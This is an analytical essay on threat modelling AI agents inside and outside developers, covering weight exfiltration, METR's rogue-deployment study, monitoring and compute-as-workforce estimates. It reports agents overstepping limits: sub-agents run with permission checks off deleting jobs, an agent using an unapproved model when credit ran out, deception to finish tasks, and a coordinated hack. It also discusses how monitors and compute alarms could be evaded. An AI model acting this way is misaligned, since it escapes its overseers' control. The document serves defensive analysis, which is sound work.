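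Treating all instances together as the attacker, rather than just one, can raise or lower the estimated risk. Suppose a monitor catches nine harmful attempts in ten, and its misses are independent. A single attempt then has a 10% chance of getting past. If thirty instances each try once, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so the monitor gives little protection against a harm that needs only one success, such as leaking a password. But if the plan fails unless all thirty attempts go unnoticed, its chance of success is 0.1³⁰, which is effectively zero. Independence is doubtful for copies of one model, since a trick that gets past the monitor once may work all thirty times. An author who treats the instances as a single attacker should therefore say how they coordinate and what happens after the first alarm. Each of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed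 in September 2026 involved a single instance, with no attempt to coordinate.

Authors also choose whether to describe the typical deployment, the most permissive one that exists, or a worst case that nobody can rule out. The blog rud.is (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off and no monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A profile of the typical research agent would have listed both the checks and the monitoring. If one in a thousand of 30,000 agents ran this way, there would be thirty of them at any moment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still being built, to stop employees from accidentally running agents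 with weaker safeguards.

The typical case is the right basis for estimating the harm from everyday mistakes. The most permissive case is better for a misaligned model, because a fault in the weights is present in every instance, including the one with the widest access. Assuming the worst case is safer still, but it can lead a company to spend its budget guarding against access that no agent has.

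Finally, the profile can describe either the intended configuration or a verified one. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and that agents are benign but fallible. These assumptions help isolate the harm caused by granting too much access, but they are a poor basis for concluding that an agent can't reach the internet, since a wrong setting is one of the likelier ways it could. To verify a restriction, someone has to try the forbidden action from the agent's position and see it fail, and the profile should give the date of the test. Testing all twelve entries would take a lot of work, but any entry that is the only barrier to a serious attack path should be tested.

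### What published threat models assume

Anthropic has published some of the clearest statements of a starting position. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, begins from a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization". Staff use the model widely as an autonomous agent, including in work that uses computing resources, but it has no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concludes that limits on these affordances aren't enough on their own to rule out any of the six harmful paths it considers. Two of these paths are the model copying itself out of the company and running agents persistently inside it without authorisation. The argument for low risk therefore has to rest on evidence about the model's alignment and on monitoring and security.

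Anthropic considered eight paths in February 2026. Its April update left out two of them, sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. Anthropic omitted paths that depend on outside use because only a small set of customers had access to Mythos Preview. But the number of customers may not be a good guide to what the model can reach, since one customer with classified networks can matter more than a million who use it for everyday tasks. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues cite press reports that the US National Security Agency uses limited-release models, mainly to look for exploitable vulnerabilities, and the headline of one of those stories, from 19 April, names Mythos. Scanning for vulnerabilities is very different from making government decisions, so the omission may have been harmless.

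Other papers settle some of the four choices and leave the rest open. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, treats untrusted agents as one coordinated adversary, although it says it doesn't expect them to be that coordinated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For a misaligned agent, however, it gives the position as "None" and the knowledge as not applicable, on the grounds that the threat emerges from training. The agent still has a position, such as a login on a hospital server, even though training may well explain its goal, and most of the available precautions depend on that position. Six of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed specify no threat model.

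A threat matrix, which is a table of tactics and techniques that an attacker might use, can deliberately leave the starting position open. Its author assumes that the agent is already misaligned, whatever the cause, and that its skills match or exceed those of the best current models. The author doesn't specify the agent's tools, permissions or network connection, and allows the developer's security to be anywhere from basic to very strong. Each technique applies only where the agent has the access that the technique needs, so a shop and an AI laboratory can use the same matrix. But neither can use it to work out which techniques are available to its own agents without adding a profile of their access. Without that profile, readers may take the whole table as a description of what any rogue agent can do.

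*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the people and machines that are supposed to keep a system within safe limits. It adapts a method from safety engineering in which analysts list the losses to prevent, draw the chain of commands and feedback, and look for ways each link could fail. This can reveal problems that a list of resources would miss, even when no component malfunctions, such as a supervisor acting on stale information. The analysis doesn't yet fully cover systems with several agents, and it would still need a resource profile to show how far a failure could spread.

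### Whether full profiles are too many to write

Twelve entries with only three levels each allow 3¹², or 531,441, different profiles. An organisation only needs profiles of its own agents, but a company with tens of thousands of agents on changing tasks could not write even those by hand. If requiring full profiles means that nobody writes any, a shorter form would be better.

Writing profiles for types of agent can save work. *AgentBound* (2025) extracted 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched them to permissions like those on an Android phone, so that an agent that retrieves web pages gets internet access. It then removed some permissions and merged others, such as precise and approximate location. Templates like this would cover much ordinary use. But phone permissions weren't designed for an attacker that can run in thousands of copies, and a template can't show that one employee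 has switched off the checks.

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, offer a way to decide what to restrict without mapping everything first. An organisation tests an AI system on multiple-choice questions that resemble its real work and collects the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, analysts list the affordances and permissions that the system would need to act on it. They then remove whatever the wrong answers need and the right answer doesn't. If N(x) is the set of affordances and permissions needed for answer x, the set to restrict is

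(N(wrong₁) ∪ N(wrong₂) ∪ …) \ N(right).

Pistillo and his co-authors give an example question about secrecy markings. An analyst cleared for Secret material asks for a summary of eleven pages of notes from a Top Secret briefing, and some lines have no marking. The wrong answers are to mark all those lines Top Secret without telling anyone, to mark them Unclassified and use them, or to use them as they are. The right answer is to propose markings for a person to confirm, leave the lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst. Working backwards, they list four affordances and ten permissions, and remove two of the permissions: editing the notes to add markings, and drawing summaries from unmarked lines. The question is only an illustration, and they don't report testing an AI system on it.

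The restrictions in this example also depend heavily on enforcement, which Pistillo and his co-authors assume to be effective. The system has to read the unmarked lines to propose markings for them, so a file permission can't keep those lines out of its summary. The organisation would probably need two separate runs, one that proposes markings and one that sees only marked lines and writes the summary. The two restrictions also wouldn't make the system tell the analyst that it had left anything out, and Pistillo and his co-authors suggest a separate requirement for that.

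The method works better against mistakes than against an adversary. A misaligned system could answer every test question correctly and then misuse a permission it needed to answer them, such as permission to read Top Secret documents. Pistillo and his co-authors acknowledge that benchmarks have gaps and that systems may recognise a test, and they present the method as a complement to fuller threat modelling. It is an easy way to find permissions that an agent never needed. For an organisation without profiles, that may be the most useful place to start.

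Experiments offer some support for the view that a few entries decide most cases, so an author can ignore the others. Jannes Elstner, summarising experiments on scheming (roughly, a model covertly pursuing goals that its operators did not intend), reports that removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59% to 7%. The baseline rate was near zero in all but one case, so the 59% presumably came from a prompt designed to provoke scheming. More oversight sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25%, so an author who guesses which entries matter may get even the direction of their effect wrong. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes a more systematic approach, measuring how 12 features of the environment affected the rate at which models did things that nobody had authorised. Results of this kind show which entries change a model's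 behaviour, but not which ones limit the damage once it misbehaves.

For damage, the three profiles in the table partly support the reply. The damage the chatbot can do depends almost entirely on its tools and network reach, and its memory and knowledge hardly matter. For the laptop agent, the logins matter most. For the research agent, access to training data and code and the lack of human review matter most. A few entries do decide each case, but they differ from case to case, and an author can't know which to fill in without a quick look at all twelve.

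That look can consist of five questions. Can the agent run arbitrary programs? Can it obtain or create credentials? Can it read or change any model's weights or training data? Can it start other agents? Can it do something irreversible before a person sees it? If someone has checked that all five answers are no, a template will probably do. Any yes calls for a full profile, at least for the most permissive agent of that type. The questions would still miss harms from combined modest powers, such as being able to both read every employee's calendar and write to journalists.

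## Inside the developer or outside it, and access to the model's own weights

The company that trains a model usually uses it too, and its staff can connect an agent to things that no customer could offer, including the code and computers that will produce the next model. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This definition is awkward for threat modelling because staff use would stop counting as internal once the company began selling the model, even though the agents on the research cluster would keep the same logins. It makes more sense to count all use by the developer's staff as internal, whether or not the company also sells the model.

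### How the two starting positions differ

The table compares typical cases.

| | Used by the developer's staff | Sold to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code that trains, tests and monitors models | The customer's own code, if any |
| Clusters | Jobs on the computers that train and run models | Requests to the developer's service, plus the customer's machines |
| Credentials | Often a researcher's own logins | Whatever the customer grants |
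| Training runs | May prepare data, start runs or edit the code that scores them | No part in them |
| Release stage | Starts weeks before release, and some models never leave it | After the developer's release tests |
| Safeguards | Sometimes reduced | On by default, reduced for a few partners |
| Supervision | By the company that made the model | By the customer, who may know little about it |

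The release stage matters because a developer knows least about a model when it is new. Apollo Research warns that a company may discover what an internal system can do through everyday use, before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use the model more widely as an agent. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day, so the first internal users were in effect still testing the model.

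Some models are used only inside the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which it does not plan to release, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff use it heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A threat model that covered only released products would have left out what was probably the company's most capable model at the time.

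Safeguards can also differ between deployments outside the developer. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic designed these safeguards mainly against human misuse, but a filter that checks the model's output in real time should also obstruct an agent that begins an attack on its own. An agent at a partner company may therefore face fewer restrictions than an agent at an ordinary customer, although neither has a login at Anthropic.

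Some users are hard to classify as inside or outside the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several of its models. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or customer data. An analyst who had sorted every user into staff or customers would probably have missed these contractors, so filling in the table's rows for each group of users is safer than relying on the word "internal".

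### Four relations to the weights

An AI agent's "access to its own weights" can mean several things, and the attacks open to the agent depend on which kind of access it has.

Every model runs from its weights, but this alone does not give an agent access to them. A server with specialised chips holds the weights in memory. The agent's commands usually run on another machine, and only text passes between the two.

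An agent may also be able to start more copies of the model. It would ordinarily do this by sending more requests to the developer's service, as any customer with a key and some money can. The service counts these requests and can refuse them, and the developer can stop all the copies by cancelling the key. On the developer's own cluster, if the software loads the weights on request, an agent that can submit jobs could start a new server for the model without opening the weight files. The developer would have to notice that server before it could shut it down.

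An agent with read access to the weight files can open them as data and copy them to any storage where it can write, so it can make duplicates inside the company's network. Permission to change the files is separate, and an agent that has it could alter a model other people rely on, even if it could never copy the files.

Moving the weights out takes time as well as access, and the copy is of no use unless the destination has the hardware to run the model. If the files contain S bytes and the connection carries B bytes a second, then

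transfer time = S / B.

If a model's weights total two terabytes, copying them out takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second and about 23 days at one megabyte a second. A cap on outbound traffic can therefore give defenders weeks to notice a theft, as long as it applies to all routes out of the network combined.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights in May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had none that was publicly known. Under such a rule, an agent using one researcher's login still has to persuade a second person, or another AI system if the company lets AI systems give approvals.

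Anthropic's 2024 plans, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in the history of its safety policy, went further. Access to weights would be temporary, and researchers would get tools for working without opening the files. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The automated accounts are especially relevant because an AI agent may well work through one.

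Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures would hold against the model itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, counts ten controls in Anthropic's account of its weight security, including caps on outbound traffic and physical security keys. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. The post also notes that Anthropic designed this level of protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and put sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope. An AI agent on the research cluster is more like an insider than a hacktivist. The ten controls may still stop it, but meeting a standard written for other attackers doesn't show that they would.

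### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the first systematic outside study of what agents could do inside the companies that develop them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published it in May. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details to disclose, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than products, it could include unreleased models, and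 it can repeat the study without waiting for a launch.

METR asked whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

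To assess means, METR used four of its own benchmarks and two others, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public reports of how AI performs at real work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of an opponent.

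A small rogue deployment needs little of what the agents lacked. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent would have to obtain roughly as much computing power as its human user could, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. An agent inside the developer often starts with much of the access it needs, because it inherits the permissions of the employee who runs it, and researchers can usually start jobs on a cluster. The same model running as a shop's chatbot would not have the access needed to start a deployment.

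To assess motive, METR relied mostly on real incidents from system cards (the documents that developers publish about new models), the companies' private reports and its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. In one case that 80,000 Hours recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an account for an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit, so Claude found somebody offering a free AI model online and used that instead. A shortage of computing power could plausibly lead an agent to start an unapproved deployment to finish its task.

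METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours presents rogue deployments as a way for models to pursue their own goals, which suggests more ambition than this evidence supports. This difference in ambition may not matter much for a small deployment, since an agent that wants to finish its task and an agent that wants to take over would both begin by taking computing power. It matters a great deal later, because an agent that only wants to finish its task has little reason to keep the deployment going afterwards, let alone resist a shutdown.

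The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most capable models had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work, and the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside found weaknesses, but estimated that the company would catch a misaligned model within days or weeks.

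METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Their ability to start a rogue deployment depends heavily on the access that companies grant, so a company could reduce it by granting less. The limits on robustness depend more on the models' weaknesses in strategy and stealth, and developers are working hard to make models better at strategy.

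METR is unusually open about the limits of its independence. Any company could have left the pilot without public disclosure before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any company left besides the four that stayed. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

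These concessions would mostly make the companies look safer than they were, so they cast little doubt on the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. They give more reason to doubt the reassuring part of the conclusions, but much of the evidence for that part comes from METR's own tests of what the models could do, and a company could not have improved those results by redacting text.

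Time has probably weakened the reassuring half of METR's findings more than redaction did. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026 but had apparently published no second report by early December. Developers have since started using several models that are more capable, so the limits METR found in March are weak evidence about current agents.

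### What developers disclose about internal access

Anthropic has published a series of reports that treat its own models as possible attackers. Its current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of a newer effort to publish accounts of model behaviour between those reports.

The newest full report is the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It covers Model 2 as well as models on sale, and has sections on review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use, and weight security. It considers eight paths to catastrophic harm, including the two that the April update left out. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity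 tests.

Earlier reports were narrower. The April update covered a single model, Mythos Preview. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered much the same danger under the heading "Sabotage". That month Anthropic also published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, because it had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. The series' pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) drew mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4.

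Since that pilot, the reports have covered self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights out of the company, separately from rogue internal deployment. This separation is useful because an unapproved group of agents on the company's cluster only needs a way to run the model, so it could exist even if the company protected its weight files perfectly.

In the August report, Anthropic concludes that the harm from self-exfiltration is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment behind it is of a known kind, or of a kind that appears only in particular situations. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from getting out, and sees no reason to presume that Model 2's escape would do limited harm. The second objection is hard to answer by listing controls on the cluster, because it concerns what happens once the model is beyond them.

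Outside reviewers have seen more than the public, though not always much more. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had withheld from publication. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied its internal review of the February report, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but redacted nothing. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether a cluster blocks outbound traffic.

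*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, summarises a March 2026 post in which OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Monitoring covered about 99.9% of their traffic. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The coverage rate doesn't show what the agents can access, because an agent that can submit training runs counts the same as one that can only edit a web page. Google DeepMind's control roadmap is likewise mainly a plan for defences rather than a list of what AI systems can access.

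Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this. A public list of the accounts that can read weight files would help thieves. It could also help the AI system itself, because published reports end up in search results and training data. According to the post on rud.is, Anthropic cites this as its reason for withholding certain weaknesses from the August report.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers send indicators about insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. The public would get only a summary, but someone outside the company would at least know which controls had exceptions.

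### What the law requires for internal use

Three sets of rules already deal with internal use: California's transparency law for the most advanced AI (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's code of practice. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, all three require developers of the most advanced models to make and carry out plans for managing the risks from internal use, and to produce reports that describe their safeguards and the remaining risks. The paper proposes a single report format that would satisfy all three, with a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

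80,000 Hours said in May 2026 that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only from the point of sale. That seems to be a mistake, or at least a much narrower reading than Anthropic's. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk that it describes as consistent with California's, and that definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A company stores and uses a model before it sells it. The proposal would also class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

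It is less clear whether Illinois's Senate Bill 315 places any duty on internal use. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists the bill, alongside SB 53 and the European code, among the enacted and proposed frameworks that mention loss of control. But a law can mention loss of control and still apply only to products.

Wording of this kind also decides how far older laws reach. In its 2025 study, Apollo Research examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. It found that "deploy" could often mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include a developer's own use. Some texts use "placing on the market" for sales and "putting into service" for internal use. Much of this depended on interpretation, so a company could probably have argued for a narrow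 reading.

According to the reporting guide, California, New York and the European code require developers to plan and report. Developers still decide how much access an agent gets, so a company might comply by honestly reporting that its agents can reach almost everything. Apollo Research contrasts this with chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation, where strict rules on handling dangerous products apply before the products go on the market, or regardless of whether they ever do. It recommends that AI companies set tiers of internal access based on need and have a dedicated board oversee internal deployment, which would change an AI system's starting position rather than only describe it.

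### Whether internal use is the more dangerous start

Apollo Research argues that internal use is more dangerous than external use. An AI system that helps to build its successor could pass on its own faults, modify the training process or leave hidden copies of itself on company machines. Each generation might do more of the research than the last, with people understanding less of it. A customer's agent doesn't start with the access to do any of this. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI company is an attractive target because of its computing power.

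Anthropic broadly agrees. In its August report, it claims that the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. But it rates the harm from external use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and the corresponding harm from internal use as "likely" to be. So by Anthropic's own account, its defences are weaker against what happens on customers' machines.

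When a model runs inside the company that developed it, people who know the model run the monitors, and the company can tighten every agent's permissions. Outside customers set their own permissions, and many will never read a log. The developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a hospital's network, and if it discovered a fault, it would have to persuade thousands of customers to change their settings.

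The larger number of external agents is another reason to think external use is worse, at least for some harms. The total expected harm in a setting is the number of agents multiplied by the average expected harm from each. Suppose a company has 30,000 agents working internally and its customers have 30 million. Internal use is then more dangerous overall only if the average internal agent carries more than 1,000 times the expected harm of the average external one.

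For ordinary accidents, such as deleted files, a ratio of 1,000 is hard to believe, so most of the expected damage will happen at customers. For corrupted training data or stolen weights, the ratio could easily be higher, because most customers' agents have almost no chance of reaching either. Permanent loss of control is harder to classify, since it might begin with stolen weights or with an agent in a badly supervised power company. An AI inside the developer can also pass the same fault on to later models, which is a reason to put the internal route first in a threat model about lasting loss of control.

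An agent that starts outside the developer might try to break in. Anthropic says its security concerns include outside attacks on its systems that use its own or other companies' models. How much starting outside limits an agent therefore depends partly on how well the developer defends against ordinary intruders.

The best-known incidents of summer 2026 fit neither heading well, because they began in tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of another company, Hugging Face. METR's president discussed the case before a US Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards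 and had internet access by mistake. So these models had the reduced safeguards typical of internal use, but on machines Anthropic didn't control. A developer that classes its agents only as internal or external could easily leave such a test off both lists.

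## Parallel copies and computing power as a workforce

The number of instances of an AI system that can run at once depends on the available inference compute and how much each instance uses. To fill in the labour entry of an AI's resource profile, an analyst therefore has to convert computing power into a number of workers, rather than count members as they could for a gang.

### From tokens to full-time schedules

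Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a set of chips can produce T tokens a second in total, and each instance produces t tokens a second, then

instances = T / t.

Chips that produce 10,000 tokens a second can therefore run 200 instances at 50 tokens a second each.

Instances don't sleep, so they can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. The 200 instances fill 200 × 168/40 = 840 full-time schedules. This number counts hours and leaves out how much gets done in them. A fuller estimate is

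worker-equivalents = instances × (hours run per week / 40) × speed × success rate,

where speed is the number of hours of human work that an instance attempts in an hour, and the success rate is the share of that work that is good enough to use. If the instances work at three times human speed and half of their work is usable, the 840 schedules are worth 1,260 workers. At human speed, with a tenth of the work usable, they are worth 84.

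The success rate depends on the job. The agents that METR tested did much better at software projects they could easily check than at tasks that needed strategy or stealth. The same chips might therefore do the work of a thousand programmers but only a handful of competent intruders. Failure is also worse for an attacker. A programmer whose code fails a test can try again, but a failed intrusion may set off an alarm, so multiplying by the success rate probably overstates the labour available for an attack.

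T and t should count only the tokens that the model writes. The input grows with every step of a run, so counting it would greatly overstate the number of instances. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents are mostly rereading text they have already processed. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, mentions that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That is about 23 million tokens a second, enough for 460,000 instances at 50 tokens a second if every token counts as output. If there are 25 input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes for Meta, it is enough for only about 18,000.

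An agent also writes nothing while it waits for a web page to load or a program to finish, so t should be its average writing speed over the whole run. Using the model's top writing speed instead will undercount the instances.

### What one rack of chips can run

Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second. It first calculated a theoretical output from how fast the chips can do arithmetic and how fast they can move data from memory. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory each time it writes a token, but they can use one reading for many users at once, so serving more users together raises the total output until arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI then lowered the theoretical result based on 111 test runs on real hardware.

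This figure assumes that each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With longer inputs, the chips have to compute and read more for every new token. Epoch AI estimated the total output of the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips, as of late 2025, at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. The longest requests it considered had 128,000 tokens of input. If the single rack slows by the factor of 40 between the ends of that range, it produces about 10,000 tokens a second, the throughput in the example above.

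The table shows how much the answer for one rack can vary. The slower speed, 35 tokens a second, is the minimum that Epoch AI assumed users would accept. The faster speed, 180, is the highest of three targets in a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026).

| Input per request | Tokens a second per instance | Instances | Full-time schedules |
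|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 35 | 11,400 | 48,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | 180 | 2,200 | 9,300 |
| 128,000 tokens | 35 | 290 | 1,200 |
| 128,000 tokens | 180 | 56 | 230 |

The number of schedules varies by a factor of about 200 before any discount for failure. The fast rows are somewhat optimistic, since Artificial Analysis notes that a system's total output falls when it serves fewer agents at higher speed. Its recorded coding sessions average about 27,000 input tokens per request and reach about 131,000, so a realistic figure for coding agents probably lies between the extremes. Hardware also makes a large difference. NVIDIA reports that, at the fastest target, its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. Although this is a vendor's best case, it is reason enough not to infer the number of agents from a data centre's electricity supply alone.

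### Estimates for the whole industry

Estimates of how many copies of an AI could run at once predate useful AI agents. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky noted that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. From this he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate was central to his argument that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if none was smarter than a person.

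Later estimates start from actual chips. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, concluded that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of agents the whole industry could run. Because the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, they used memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to project the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would match the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, the same factor of 4.2 as in the worked example. With the cheaper model DeepSeek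 V4 Pro, the hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

These estimates assume that all the hardware runs agents, but developers also need chips for training. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could hold back some of the hardware. They count only hours of work, and say that the quality of agents' work varies.

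The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because how well a chip runs agents depends on more than its arithmetic speed, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and the links between chips. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. The rate depends on the method, and in May Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and length of request.

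### Compute an AI has, can request, or would have to take

No AI system starts with the whole industry's chips, so a threat model that gives its attacker 171 million instances leaves out how the attacker got them. The analyst should distinguish between compute that people have allotted to the AI system, compute it can request, and compute it would have to take.

Allotted compute is often modest. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Over 24 hours, that averages 58 tokens a second, enough to run slightly more than one instance at 50 tokens a second. With Kimi K2.6, the same money buys about 25 million tokens, enough for nearly six instances. The budget also has to cover the engineer's own work, so an agent that misused it would have fewer tokens available, or would soon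 exhaust the allowance and draw attention.

The compute an agent can request includes jobs on a shared cluster and additional instances its harness can start. Suppose a research agent can book one rack for eight hours overnight without anyone's approval. If the rack runs 290 instances on long inputs, the booking provides 2,320 hours of work, or 58 working weeks for one person. If it runs 11,400 instances on short inputs, the booking provides 2,280 working weeks. The booking limit and the approval rule belong in the resource profile because they determine how much labour the agent can obtain without breaking into anything. If a person has to approve the booking, the plan can fail at that step.

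Compute that an agent takes after the threat model begins, for example with a stolen password, is not part of its starting position. But even one ten-thousandth of the agents in Li and Bye's estimate is 3,300 to 17,100 instances, a larger workforce than most criminal groups could hire.

It is harder to say whether anyone would notice the theft. Computing power is scarce, so someone is likely to ask why a rack is busy. Epoch AI found signs that demand was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, and Anthropic had reduced some customers' quotas at peak hours. But legitimate use is growing so fast that it is hard to define an unusual amount. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling roughly every month. At that rate, an alarm triggered by a doubling in use would go off about once a month without any theft, and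 engineers tend to switch off alarms that are so often false.

Alarms based on a share of the total have a different weakness, because the amount they can miss grows with the total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, an alarm set at a thousandth of the total could miss about six times as much power in 2027 as in 2025.

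### Work that does not divide

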